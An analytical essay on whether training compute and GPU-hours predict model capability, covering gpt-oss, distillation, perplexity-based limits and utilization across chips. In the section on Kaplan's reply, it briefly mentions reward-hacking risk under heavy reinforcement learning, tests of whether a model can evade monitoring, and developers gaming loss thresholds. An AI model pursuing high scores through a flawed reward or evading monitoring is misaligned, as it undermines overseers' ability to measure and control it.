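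The abstract does give K3's active parameter count, 104 billion, which the launch post left out. By the rule of six, each trillion training tokens therefore took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2. If K3 used the same number, its raw compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its effective compute, with K2's methods as the reference, would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

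### The objection that effective compute can explain anything

When a model does better or worse than expected from its FLOP, an analyst can credit better methods or blame overtraining. Critics can fairly object that an adjustment this flexible can explain any result after the fact and so has no predictive value.

The size of the adjustment depends partly on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers. Both figures are correct for the same models.

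The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Epoch AI's essay looks at Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model that scores 94 per cent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its training took 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, between a tenth and a thousandth of what models with similar scores used. Outside mathematics it may misread a request or answer a loosely related mathematical question instead, so its effective compute, though very high on the AIME, would be low on most other tests.

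Ho and colleagues' equation has the same weakness when applied to a single model. They measure the model's score and compute, take k from the three families, and solve for b, but there is always a value of b that fits the score.

gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 show how this can go wrong in practice. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has roughly the same raw compute as gpt-oss-120b. With Nesov's correction, gpt-oss-120b has a third to a fifth as much effective compute, and at 11 to 20 ECI points per tenfold it should score 5 to 14 points lower than R1. It scores only 1.4 points below the updated R1, so the raw totals gave the better prediction. An analyst could reply that OpenAI released its model about eight months after V3, and that at sixfold a year this is worth a factor of about three, which cancels most of the penalty. That may well be the true explanation. But an analyst who adds the second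 correction only after seeing the scores has tested neither.

The objection is strong when effective compute is used to explain one model's score, but weaker when it is used to forecast scores. A forecaster can choose the reference method, benchmark and yearly gain before a model comes out, then publish a prediction that can be checked against the actual score. But if the yearly gain could be anywhere between 1 and 50, the predicted range may be so wide that almost any score would fit it. The adjustment is most useful for comparing models of the same date, developer and purpose, because the uncertain gains from methods and data largely cancel, leaving the differences in size and training text.

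## The case that the figure says little about capability

Sceptics argue that a GPU-hour figure, adjusted or not, no longer helps much in judging a model. They cite cases like the two gpt-oss models, which should suit a comparison by training compute because they share a developer, a release date and a purpose. The larger model can score anywhere from 50 to 93 per cent on the same mathematics test, depending on a setting the user picks. At the top setting, the smaller model nearly matches it with about a tenth of the training hours.

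### One model at three levels of effort

Both gpt-oss models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The user sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. A higher setting makes the chain longer but doesn't change the weights or the compute used to train them.

OpenAI reports these scores as percentages. MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, and SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software bugs. The models had no tools, such as a web browser, for AIME and GPQA.

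| Test | 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high removes 85 per cent of its errors on AIME 2025, 40 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 29 per cent on MMLU. Longer reasoning helps most where the model can work towards an answer and check it, and least where it has to recall a fact.

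The extra compute used for reasoning is tiny compared with training compute. gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a billionth of the model's estimated training compute.

Comparing models at their best setting, as most published scores do, removes the ambiguity. But the ability to use 20,000 tokens productively comes largely from reinforcement learning, and two models with the same pretraining can have had very different amounts of it.

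### A tenth of the hours

At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scores only 0.8 points below gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 and 1.7 below it on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is larger on MMLU (4.7 points), GPQA Diamond (8.6) and HealthBench, which uses realistic conversations about health (15 points, 42.5 against 57.6).

More reasoning effort can make up for the smaller training run on some tests but not on others. On AIME and SWE-bench, gpt-oss-20b at high effort easily beats gpt-oss-120b at medium. On MMLU, the smaller model at high effort still scores slightly below the larger one at low. The gap is wider on SimpleQA, which tests recall with short factual questions that the models answered without web access. gpt-oss-120b gets 16.8 per cent right and gpt-oss-20b gets 6.7 per cent. In OpenAI's translated versions of MMLU, the larger model leads by 4 points in French but by 12 in Yoruba, which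 probably makes up much less of the training text.

The pattern suggests that knowledge is more closely tied to pretraining compute than skill at mathematics or programming is. A small model can apparently learn to break a problem into steps and check its work, but reasoning can't supply facts it never stored.

Comparing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b doesn't isolate the effect of training compute, though. The larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters to store facts in, and OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge tests to its size, not to its shorter training. The larger model was probably also trained on more text, and OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning either model received. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the 20b design for ten times as long and then give it identical post-training.

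The near-tie on AIME is also partly due to the test. It has 30 questions, so 0.8 points is about a quarter of one question, and both models are close to the maximum. At low effort, where scores are well below the maximum, the larger model leads by 13 points. The SWE-bench result is better evidence because neither model is close to 100 per cent.

### Similar compute, different results

Apertus 70B, which Swiss research institutions released a month after gpt-oss, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP by its developers' estimate, about 1.4 times Epoch AI's figure for gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, Apertus scores in the 60s, while gpt-oss-120b scores 85.9 at low reasoning effort and 90.0 at high. The two teams didn't test under identical conditions, and Apertus isn't a reasoning model. But raising gpt-oss-120b's effort from low to high adds only four points, so reasoning length probably doesn't account for a gap of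 around 20.

Correcting for overtraining makes the result harder to explain. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives Apertus a loss of 1.93. If gpt-oss-120b has the capacity of a 10-billion-parameter dense model, the formula gives it a loss of 1.99, even with 97 trillion tokens. Apertus should therefore be the better model unless the experts in gpt-oss make it equivalent to a dense model of nearly 40 billion parameters.

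The formula assumes both developers trained on the same kind of text, but they didn't. The Apertus team used openly available data, respected websites' opt-outs, and devoted a large share of the training to languages other than English. OpenAI focused on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which is much closer to what MMLU tests. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and science problems, and had years of experience with its own closed models. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and no one can tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

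### Capability that another model paid for

Distillation is a more direct way to get capability without much compute. A strong "teacher" model answers many problems, usually with its reasoning written out. The developer throws away the wrong answers and trains a "student" to predict the rest token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text. The student learns from worked solutions it could not have produced itself, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

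Suppose a developer distils a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each into a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. Those 10 billion tokens take about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training, or 0.01 per cent of the 3.0 × 10²⁴ estimated for the whole model. The student's GPU-hours would barely change, however much its mathematics improved. (Whether part of the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total is a question of accounting.)

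OpenAI hasn't been very specific about whether it used distillation to train gpt-oss. The model card says OpenAI post-trained the models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, its leading reasoning model at the time. The launch post mentions techniques informed by OpenAI's most advanced internal models, including o3. Neither statement means that gpt-oss was trained on o3's outputs. Distillation would explain why the 20b model is so good at mathematics for its size, but so would a good reinforcement learning recipe applied to both gpt-oss models.

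ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much Chinese developers, many of which release open weights, gain from following American companies closely. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. The article calls this "drafting" rather than distillation, after the way a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. Besides distilling, followers copy methods that a leader has already proved, buy the same training environments at lower prices and benefit from leaked secrets. The estimate is a guess about a hypothetical situation, and the benefit can't be divided cleanly among these channels. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good deal of what an open-weight model can do came from work that its own GPU-hours don't cover.

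### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo argued early in 2025 that laws on frontier AI relied on a fading assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs. Companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use because pretraining seemed to be "hitting a wall". The concern about relying on scale looks stronger today than the claim that pretraining was stalling, since OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026.

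In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

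backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, reports a clarification from McCandlish that the total includes post-training, so missing reinforcement learning compute can't explain why it is low. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks the largest Claude models may well exceed the threshold.

This is awkward for laws that define a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations, as California's and New York's do. It is weaker evidence against a link between compute and capability, because a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b, and the more capable Claude models may have used more compute than the less capable ones. Compute totals for individual models would show whether they did.

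### Whether OpenAI tuned gpt-oss to the tests

Soon after the release, critics complained that gpt-oss did well on the reasoning tests developers like to advertise and poorly on almost everything else. If they were right, its high scores would be a poor measure of its capability. The sceptics' comparisons would also be somewhat weaker evidence, because a small model that nearly matches a large one on AIME is much less impressive if the developer trained both to pass AIME.

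OpenAI's own results give some support to this view. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answers 78 per cent of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it is wrong 49 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Yet it comes close to o4-mini on most reasoning tests. It also follows its instructions less reliably than o4-mini when users try to override them. On Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, it scores 44 per cent.

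Independent comparisons also partly support the critics. The LessWrong analysis found that open models generally look better on public tests than on private ones. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3-235B scores five points higher than gpt-oss-120b with nearly the same training compute.

That same index is also the best independent evidence in OpenAI's favour. It would be hard to match Kimi K2 across so many benchmarks by preparing for only two or three. But many of the index's benchmarks test mathematics, science and programming, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at other things.

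Leaked questions don't seem to explain the AIME results. OpenAI gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2024, after the 2024 competition and before the 2025 one. gpt-oss-120b scores 95.8 per cent on the 2024 questions and 92.5 on the 2025 questions, a difference of about one question. Post-training data could be more recent than the cutoff, so this isn't conclusive. The model also nearly matches o3 on HealthBench, which tests neither mathematics nor programming. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, supplied 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and every model OpenAI tried on them beat the human average of 40 per cent. But the gpt-oss versions in that test had extra training in biology, so the result is better evidence of what the model can learn than of what the downloadable version can do.

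Critics seem right that the model is narrow, but cheating hasn't been proven. OpenAI says it concentrated on science and coding, and that smaller models know less about the world. A model built that way would score roughly this way even if nobody at the company had a particular benchmark in mind.

### Outliers and the trend

People who use compute as an indicator of capability can answer that a few surprising pairs don't refute a trend across hundreds of models. Sceptics pick those pairs because they are surprising, and few people write about the many cases in which the model with a hundred times the compute is better.

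This is a strong reply to the Apertus example. At the slope seen among 2023 model families, a 1.4-fold difference in compute should correspond to only 1.5 to 3 points on Epoch AI's index. The trend was therefore almost no guide to which of the two models would do better, and the gap between them is the kind of scatter that every study of released models has found.

The two gpt-oss models are a harder test because their training hours differ about tenfold. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, which left out reasoning models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At high reasoning effort, the larger gpt-oss model's log-odds are higher than the smaller one's by about 0.46 on MMLU and 0.53 on GPQA Diamond after correcting for guessing, but by only 0.11 on AIME 2025 and 0.07 on SWE-bench Verified. The study used a different benchmark, and the ratio of hours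 may not equal the ratio of operations. Still, the gain is more than half the expected size on the two knowledge tests and very small on the other two.

So the reply successfully defends the correlation, but it is less useful for judging a single model from its card. One model's capability can easily differ from the trend by more than the effect of a tenfold change in compute.

### Measuring capability directly

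Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so sceptics see little reason to infer its capability from training compute. The best reply is that tests are flawed too. Scores depend on the effort setting, questions leak into training data, and tests can be too easy to tell good models apart.

METR, an independent evaluation group, measures how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks hard enough to show the upper limit of its ability. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work in real jobs.

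In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the pretrained model instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity, which is based on the same loss that scaling laws describe:

log-perplexity = −(average log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 means 47 per cent. OpenAI measures this on text from its own codebase that the model hasn't trained on.

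Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the number falls. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

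Perplexity has an advantage over GPU-hours because it measures what the training achieved. Better data or a better architecture can improve it, but wasted compute does not. Comparing developers is harder because the result depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft could make a direct comparison for its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and already used the same tokenizer. Other developers might need to report the loss per byte of text.

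A larger problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores in the last column come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

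| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two have almost the same perplexity. At the slope of the 2023 families, a gain that large would have taken roughly 13 to 100 times the compute. A limit on perplexity alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning takes compute as well, so these cases count against judging models by pretraining alone, and less clearly against judging them by a compute total that includes reinforcement learning.

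OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, so a given drop in log-perplexity doesn't always correspond to the same gain in those scores.

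Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse, for example by changing how training ends, and lose almost nothing by it because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse capability score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie. He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores.

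He still considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Compute doesn't reliably set even a lower bound, since a developer can use any amount of it badly.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Much of this is easier to do with open-weight models. Perplexity, as Pachocki uses the term, is an exception because it has to be measured on the model before post-training, and OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss.

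## Comparing GPU-hours across chips, number formats and clusters

Comparing two models by GPU-hours assumes that an hour on one system provides about as much training as an hour on the other. That is reasonable for similar runs on the same cluster with the same software. Otherwise, how much training an hour provides depends on the chip, the number format, the network and how much of the reported time went into training. Converting between chips by the ratio of their peak speeds can be wrong by more than a factor of two.

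### Peak speeds

The table gives dense peaks in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. The last column shows how many H100-hours one hour on each chip would be worth if only BF16 peak mattered.

| Chip | BF16 peak | FP8 peak | H100-hours per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | Not supported | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
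| Nvidia GH200 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | About 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | About 2,300 | About 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 750 | Not supported | 0.8 |

The H100 figures come from Nvidia's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B, the A100 figure from Ciarfaglia and colleagues, and the B300's BF16 figure from Reflection, whose GB300 systems use that chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, reports that 432 TFLOP/s on an H800 is 43.7 per cent of the BF16 peak, which implies the same peak as the H100's. The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, so its peak is assumed to be the same too.

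The "sparse" peaks described earlier are especially easy to misread for the H100. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, both with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for cluster users, the asterisk means "with sparsity" and the values are half as large without it. So 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 peak and the dense FP8 peak, and someone who finds the number unlabeled can't tell which it is.

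The name "H100" is also ambiguous. The version that plugs into an ordinary server slot has a dense BF16 peak of about 756 TFLOP/s, 24 per cent below the SXM version in the table. Most large training clusters use the SXM version, so assuming SXM is safe for gpt-oss, but perhaps not for a small developer's model.

### When memory or the network sets the pace

A chip can only reach its peak speed if data arrives from memory fast enough. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so to run at its BF16 peak it has to do about 295 operations per byte. Pretraining can reach this ratio because the chip applies each parameter it loads to thousands of tokens.

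Text generation is often limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting the performance of AI systems, considers Llama 2 70B answering one user at a time. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two H100s. Those chips take about 21 milliseconds per token to read all the parameters, while the arithmetic would take about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so doubling the peak would make almost no difference. Serving many users together helps because the chips can use each parameter for several tokens each time they read it, but memory speed often remains the limit. This matters for training because reinforcement learning includes a lot of text generation.

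Another version of the H100, the NVL, has 16 per cent less peak throughput than the SXM version but 16 per cent more memory bandwidth. An hour on it could therefore be worth less than an SXM hour for pretraining and more for text generation.

The network between chips can impose a similar limit. Suppose each training step takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic followed by 10 milliseconds of communication. A chip with twice the peak arithmetic speed cuts the step from 20 milliseconds to 15, which makes training a third faster. If the software does the arithmetic and communication at the same time, the step takes 10 milliseconds on either chip.

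DeepSeek faced a similar problem with V3, whose experts were spread across machines that constantly exchanged data. Computing and communicating took about equally long, so its engineers wrote a schedule that overlapped them. The H800 made the problem harder because its links to neighbouring chips run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the team avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training and used up to 20 of each chip's processor blocks just to move data. An H800-hour can therefore match an H100-hour, but achieving this may take a lot of engineering.

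Identical chips can also run at different speeds in different clusters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that network congestion can slow a job by a factor of two or three if it is assigned to random machines in a 512-GPU cluster. Slow storage and a driver bug made the training speed of *Apertus* fluctuate until engineers moved the data to flash storage and turned off the faulty feature.

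Adding chips usually lowers the training throughput of each one. With the batch size fixed, the Apertus team measured 80 per cent efficiency at 4,096 chips relative to 32. Training on 32 chips would have taken about 20 per cent fewer GPU-hours, but about 17 years.

### Utilization in published runs

Readers can calculate a model's utilization if its developer reports the chip, the hours and enough information to count the operations. The table uses the developers' FLOP counts for Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus, and the rule of six for the rest. The Llama hours come from Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card. EngGPT2's utilization is the average its developers reported.

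| Model | Chip | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 342 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 260 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 142 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.664 million | 343 | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 312 | 32% |
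| Beam | GB300 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 million | 287 | 13% |
| EngGPT2 | A100 | 4.9 × 10²² | 235,000 | 66 | 21% |

For the EngGPT2 row, the rule of six gives 19 per cent, but EngGPT2's developers report 21 per cent. Their figure may include operations that the rule leaves out.

Three of the large runs on Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H800 and GH200) come out at 312 to 343 TFLOP/s, within 10 per cent of one another, even though Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus are dense and DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts trained partly in FP8. For large models on these chips, comparing GPU-hours directly seems reasonable.

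Peak throughput is a poor guide for comparing GPU-hours across chip generations. A GB300's peak is 2.3 times an H800's, but Beam's GB300s each did 16 per cent less useful arithmetic per hour than DeepSeek-V3's H800s. Converting Beam's GPU-hours to H800-hours by peak would therefore have overstated its training compute by a factor of 2.7. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model and was trained on new hardware, so a later run on the same chips might do much better.

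Throughput on the A100 varies just as much. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that Meta's original LLaMA 65B reached 49 per cent utilization on 2,048 A100s, or about 154 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 2.4 times EngGPT2's average. One GPU-hour of Llama 3.1 405B's training was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 A100-hours of LLaMA 65B's, or 5.2 of EngGPT2's. Converting by the ratio of the chips' peak throughputs, 3.2, would overstate the first figure and understate the second.

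The low utilization figures for the smaller Llama 3.1 models are odd, since small models are usually easier to run efficiently. Meta's card counts the total GPU time required for training each model, which may include stages that add hours but few operations. Whatever the reason, assuming a typical utilization can give misleading estimates of GPU-hours. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hours for Qwen3-8B by assuming 38 per cent utilization, the low end of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. The same method would give Llama 3.1 8B about 550,000 H100-hours, little more than a third of the 1.46 million on its card.

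A small cluster can reach very high utilization. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, reports 558 TFLOP/s per chip on 128 H100s, or 56 per cent of the BF16 peak. It cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve in practice on BF16 matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Utilization was 70 per cent of that ceiling.

### Changes during training

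A single average can hide large differences between training stages. Reflection's figures for Beam include midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that used selected data and much longer passages.

| Stage of Beam's training | MFU | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 21% | Steady running |
| Pretraining | 18% | Average over completed steps, including slow restarts |
| Midtraining, 32,000-token context | 13.7% | Median |
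| Midtraining, 512,000-token context | 7.7% | Median |

At these rates, an hour of midtraining on the longest passages yielded less than half as many counted operations as an average hour of pretraining. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report a similar decline for EngGPT2, with 21 per cent in pretraining (31 per cent at best), 14 per cent in long-context training and 8 per cent in midtraining. They attribute the midtraining drop to extra data processing and masking. Midtraining ran on only 64 chips, so cluster size can't be the cause.

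Utilization fell much less for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent when training sequences were lengthened from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Meta may have had better software, but developers also differ in which operations they count, which matters most for long sequences.

### Which operations count

The rule of six leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a term for them:

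operations per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × model width × passage length

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For passages of 8,192 tokens, the second term, which covers attention, adds about 8 per cent to the first. At 131,072 tokens it adds 134 per cent, so attention takes more arithmetic than everything else combined. Counting only comparisons with earlier tokens would halve both percentages.

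Reflection leaves this work out of Beam's MFU. The omission makes little difference in pretraining, but at 512,000 tokens Beam's chips must have been busier than the MFU of 7.7 per cent suggests. Reflection warns that differences between its figures aren't necessarily differences in efficiency.

The percentage of peak calculated for the same training run depends on the rule used to count operations. For DeepSeek-V3, the rule of six gives 35 per cent of the BF16 peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 38.9 per cent when it counts attention to earlier tokens only, and 43.7 per cent when it counts the whole grid of comparisons, half of which the model can't use. Multiplying 43.7 per cent by the hours and the peak gives a total 26 per cent higher than the rule of six does.

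Recomputing activations causes a similar discrepancy. MFU excludes this work, but some developers report hardware utilization, which includes it. *MLSYSIM* reports 57.8 per cent hardware utilization and 46.2 per cent MFU for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, so about a fifth of the arithmetic was recomputation.

Developers vary in how much they recompute activations. Meta did not recompute them when pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192-token sequences, and neither did Reflection when pretraining Beam. DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that take little compute. Two runs with the same hardware utilization can therefore differ by up to a quarter in how much training they complete per GPU-hour.

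### Reserved time and training time

Large clusters break down often. During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Faulty hardware caused most of the 419 that were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that more than 90 per cent of elapsed time still went into useful training. Midday heat caused chip speed to vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day.

At 400 TFLOP/s, the speed Meta reports for most of the run, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 26.4 million H100-hours, but the model card reports 30.84 million. Lost time can explain up to 2.9 million of the extra 4.4 million hours, and the rest may come from post-training or slower stages.

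Reflection reports that 77 per cent of the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining went into steps that contributed to the final model. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times. Restarting took a median of 9.7 minutes, and the chips then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of normal speed. The cluster spent 1.7 days on other work.

Multiplying the 18 per cent average utilization by the 77 per cent useful share gives about 14 per cent of peak over all the reserved time, close to the 13 per cent in the table. Software fixes raised the useful share to 92.3 per cent for the last fifth of the training steps. If Reflection had made these fixes before the run, Beam would have needed about 17 per cent fewer GPU-hours for the same training.

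Even "reserved" GPU-hours can be counted in different ways. Each of Reflection's racks held 72 chips, but the main job used 64 and left the other eight as spares for lower-priority work. Counting the spares would raise the GPU-hour total by an eighth.

DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours appear to leave out downtime. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, or 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek's original cost table uses the same rate, so the company probably multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens. DeepSeek says it never had to roll training back, but hardware failures would be hard to avoid on 2,048 chips over two months. If V3 had lost as much time as Beam, its pretraining would have taken about 3.5 million GPU-hours instead of 2.664 million.

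Utilization for Apertus is 32 per cent when calculated over the 6 million GPU-hours that exclude failures and downtime, but 21 per cent over the team's estimate of 8.8 million GPU-hours, which includes overheads.

### Whether FP8 operations count the same

DeepSeek-V3's average speed of 343 TFLOP/s is 35 per cent of the BF16 peak but only 17 per cent of the FP8 peak. Neither percentage is quite right as a measure of utilization, because DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the large matrix multiplications but kept more sensitive parts, including attention and the final prediction layer, in BF16 or a higher-precision format.

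The company counts about 250 billion operations per token. The rule of six accounts for 222 billion of them, so attention makes up roughly 11 per cent. If attention ran at the BF16 peak and everything else at the FP8 peak, the chip's mixed peak would be about 1,780 TFLOP/s. Measured against that peak, utilization including attention was about 22 per cent.

FP8 also requires extra steps that take time, so it rarely doubles the speed of a whole training run. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, which produced errors of nearly 2 per cent in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's software therefore moves partial sums to slower, more precise circuits at regular intervals. It also scales numbers in small groups so that a few extreme values don't make the rest less precise.

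According to its methods page, Epoch AI gives FP8 operations the same weight as operations in other formats, even though an operation might be more valuable in one format than another. The page gives no reason for this choice.

The best argument for giving FP8 and BF16 operations equal weight is that models seem to learn almost as much from each FP8 operation. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, DeepSeek found that the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16. Closing a gap of that size would take 5 to 20 per cent more compute, depending on the scaling law. Counting an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation because it takes half the chip time would therefore discount it far too much. Equal weight also makes it possible to estimate total compute from parameters and tokens without knowing the number format, which many developers don't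 disclose.

However, shorter formats carry less information, which must at some point reduce what each operation contributes. DeepSeek's result depended on careful engineering and doesn't show that FP4 would do as well. Counting operations equally across formats also makes raw FLOP a worse measure of resources, because a developer that switches to FP8 can reach a legal threshold with fewer chip-hours.

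Epoch AI's approach seems right for BF16 and FP8 when comparing capability, but it is harder to defend for FP4 without similar evidence. Epoch AI also records number formats in its database, so users who disagree can apply their own weights. It identifies the formats with a language model, which made errors on 4 per cent of a 192-model test set.

### Measured rates and gpt-oss-120b

One of the earlier estimates of the compute used in gpt-oss-120b's 2.1 million H100-hours was based on DeepSeek-V3's speed. The table compares that speed with those of other runs on Hopper chips, then lists the speeds that two published estimates would require.

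| Speed taken from | TFLOP/s per chip | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 35 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 260 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 64 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 312 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 77 trillion |
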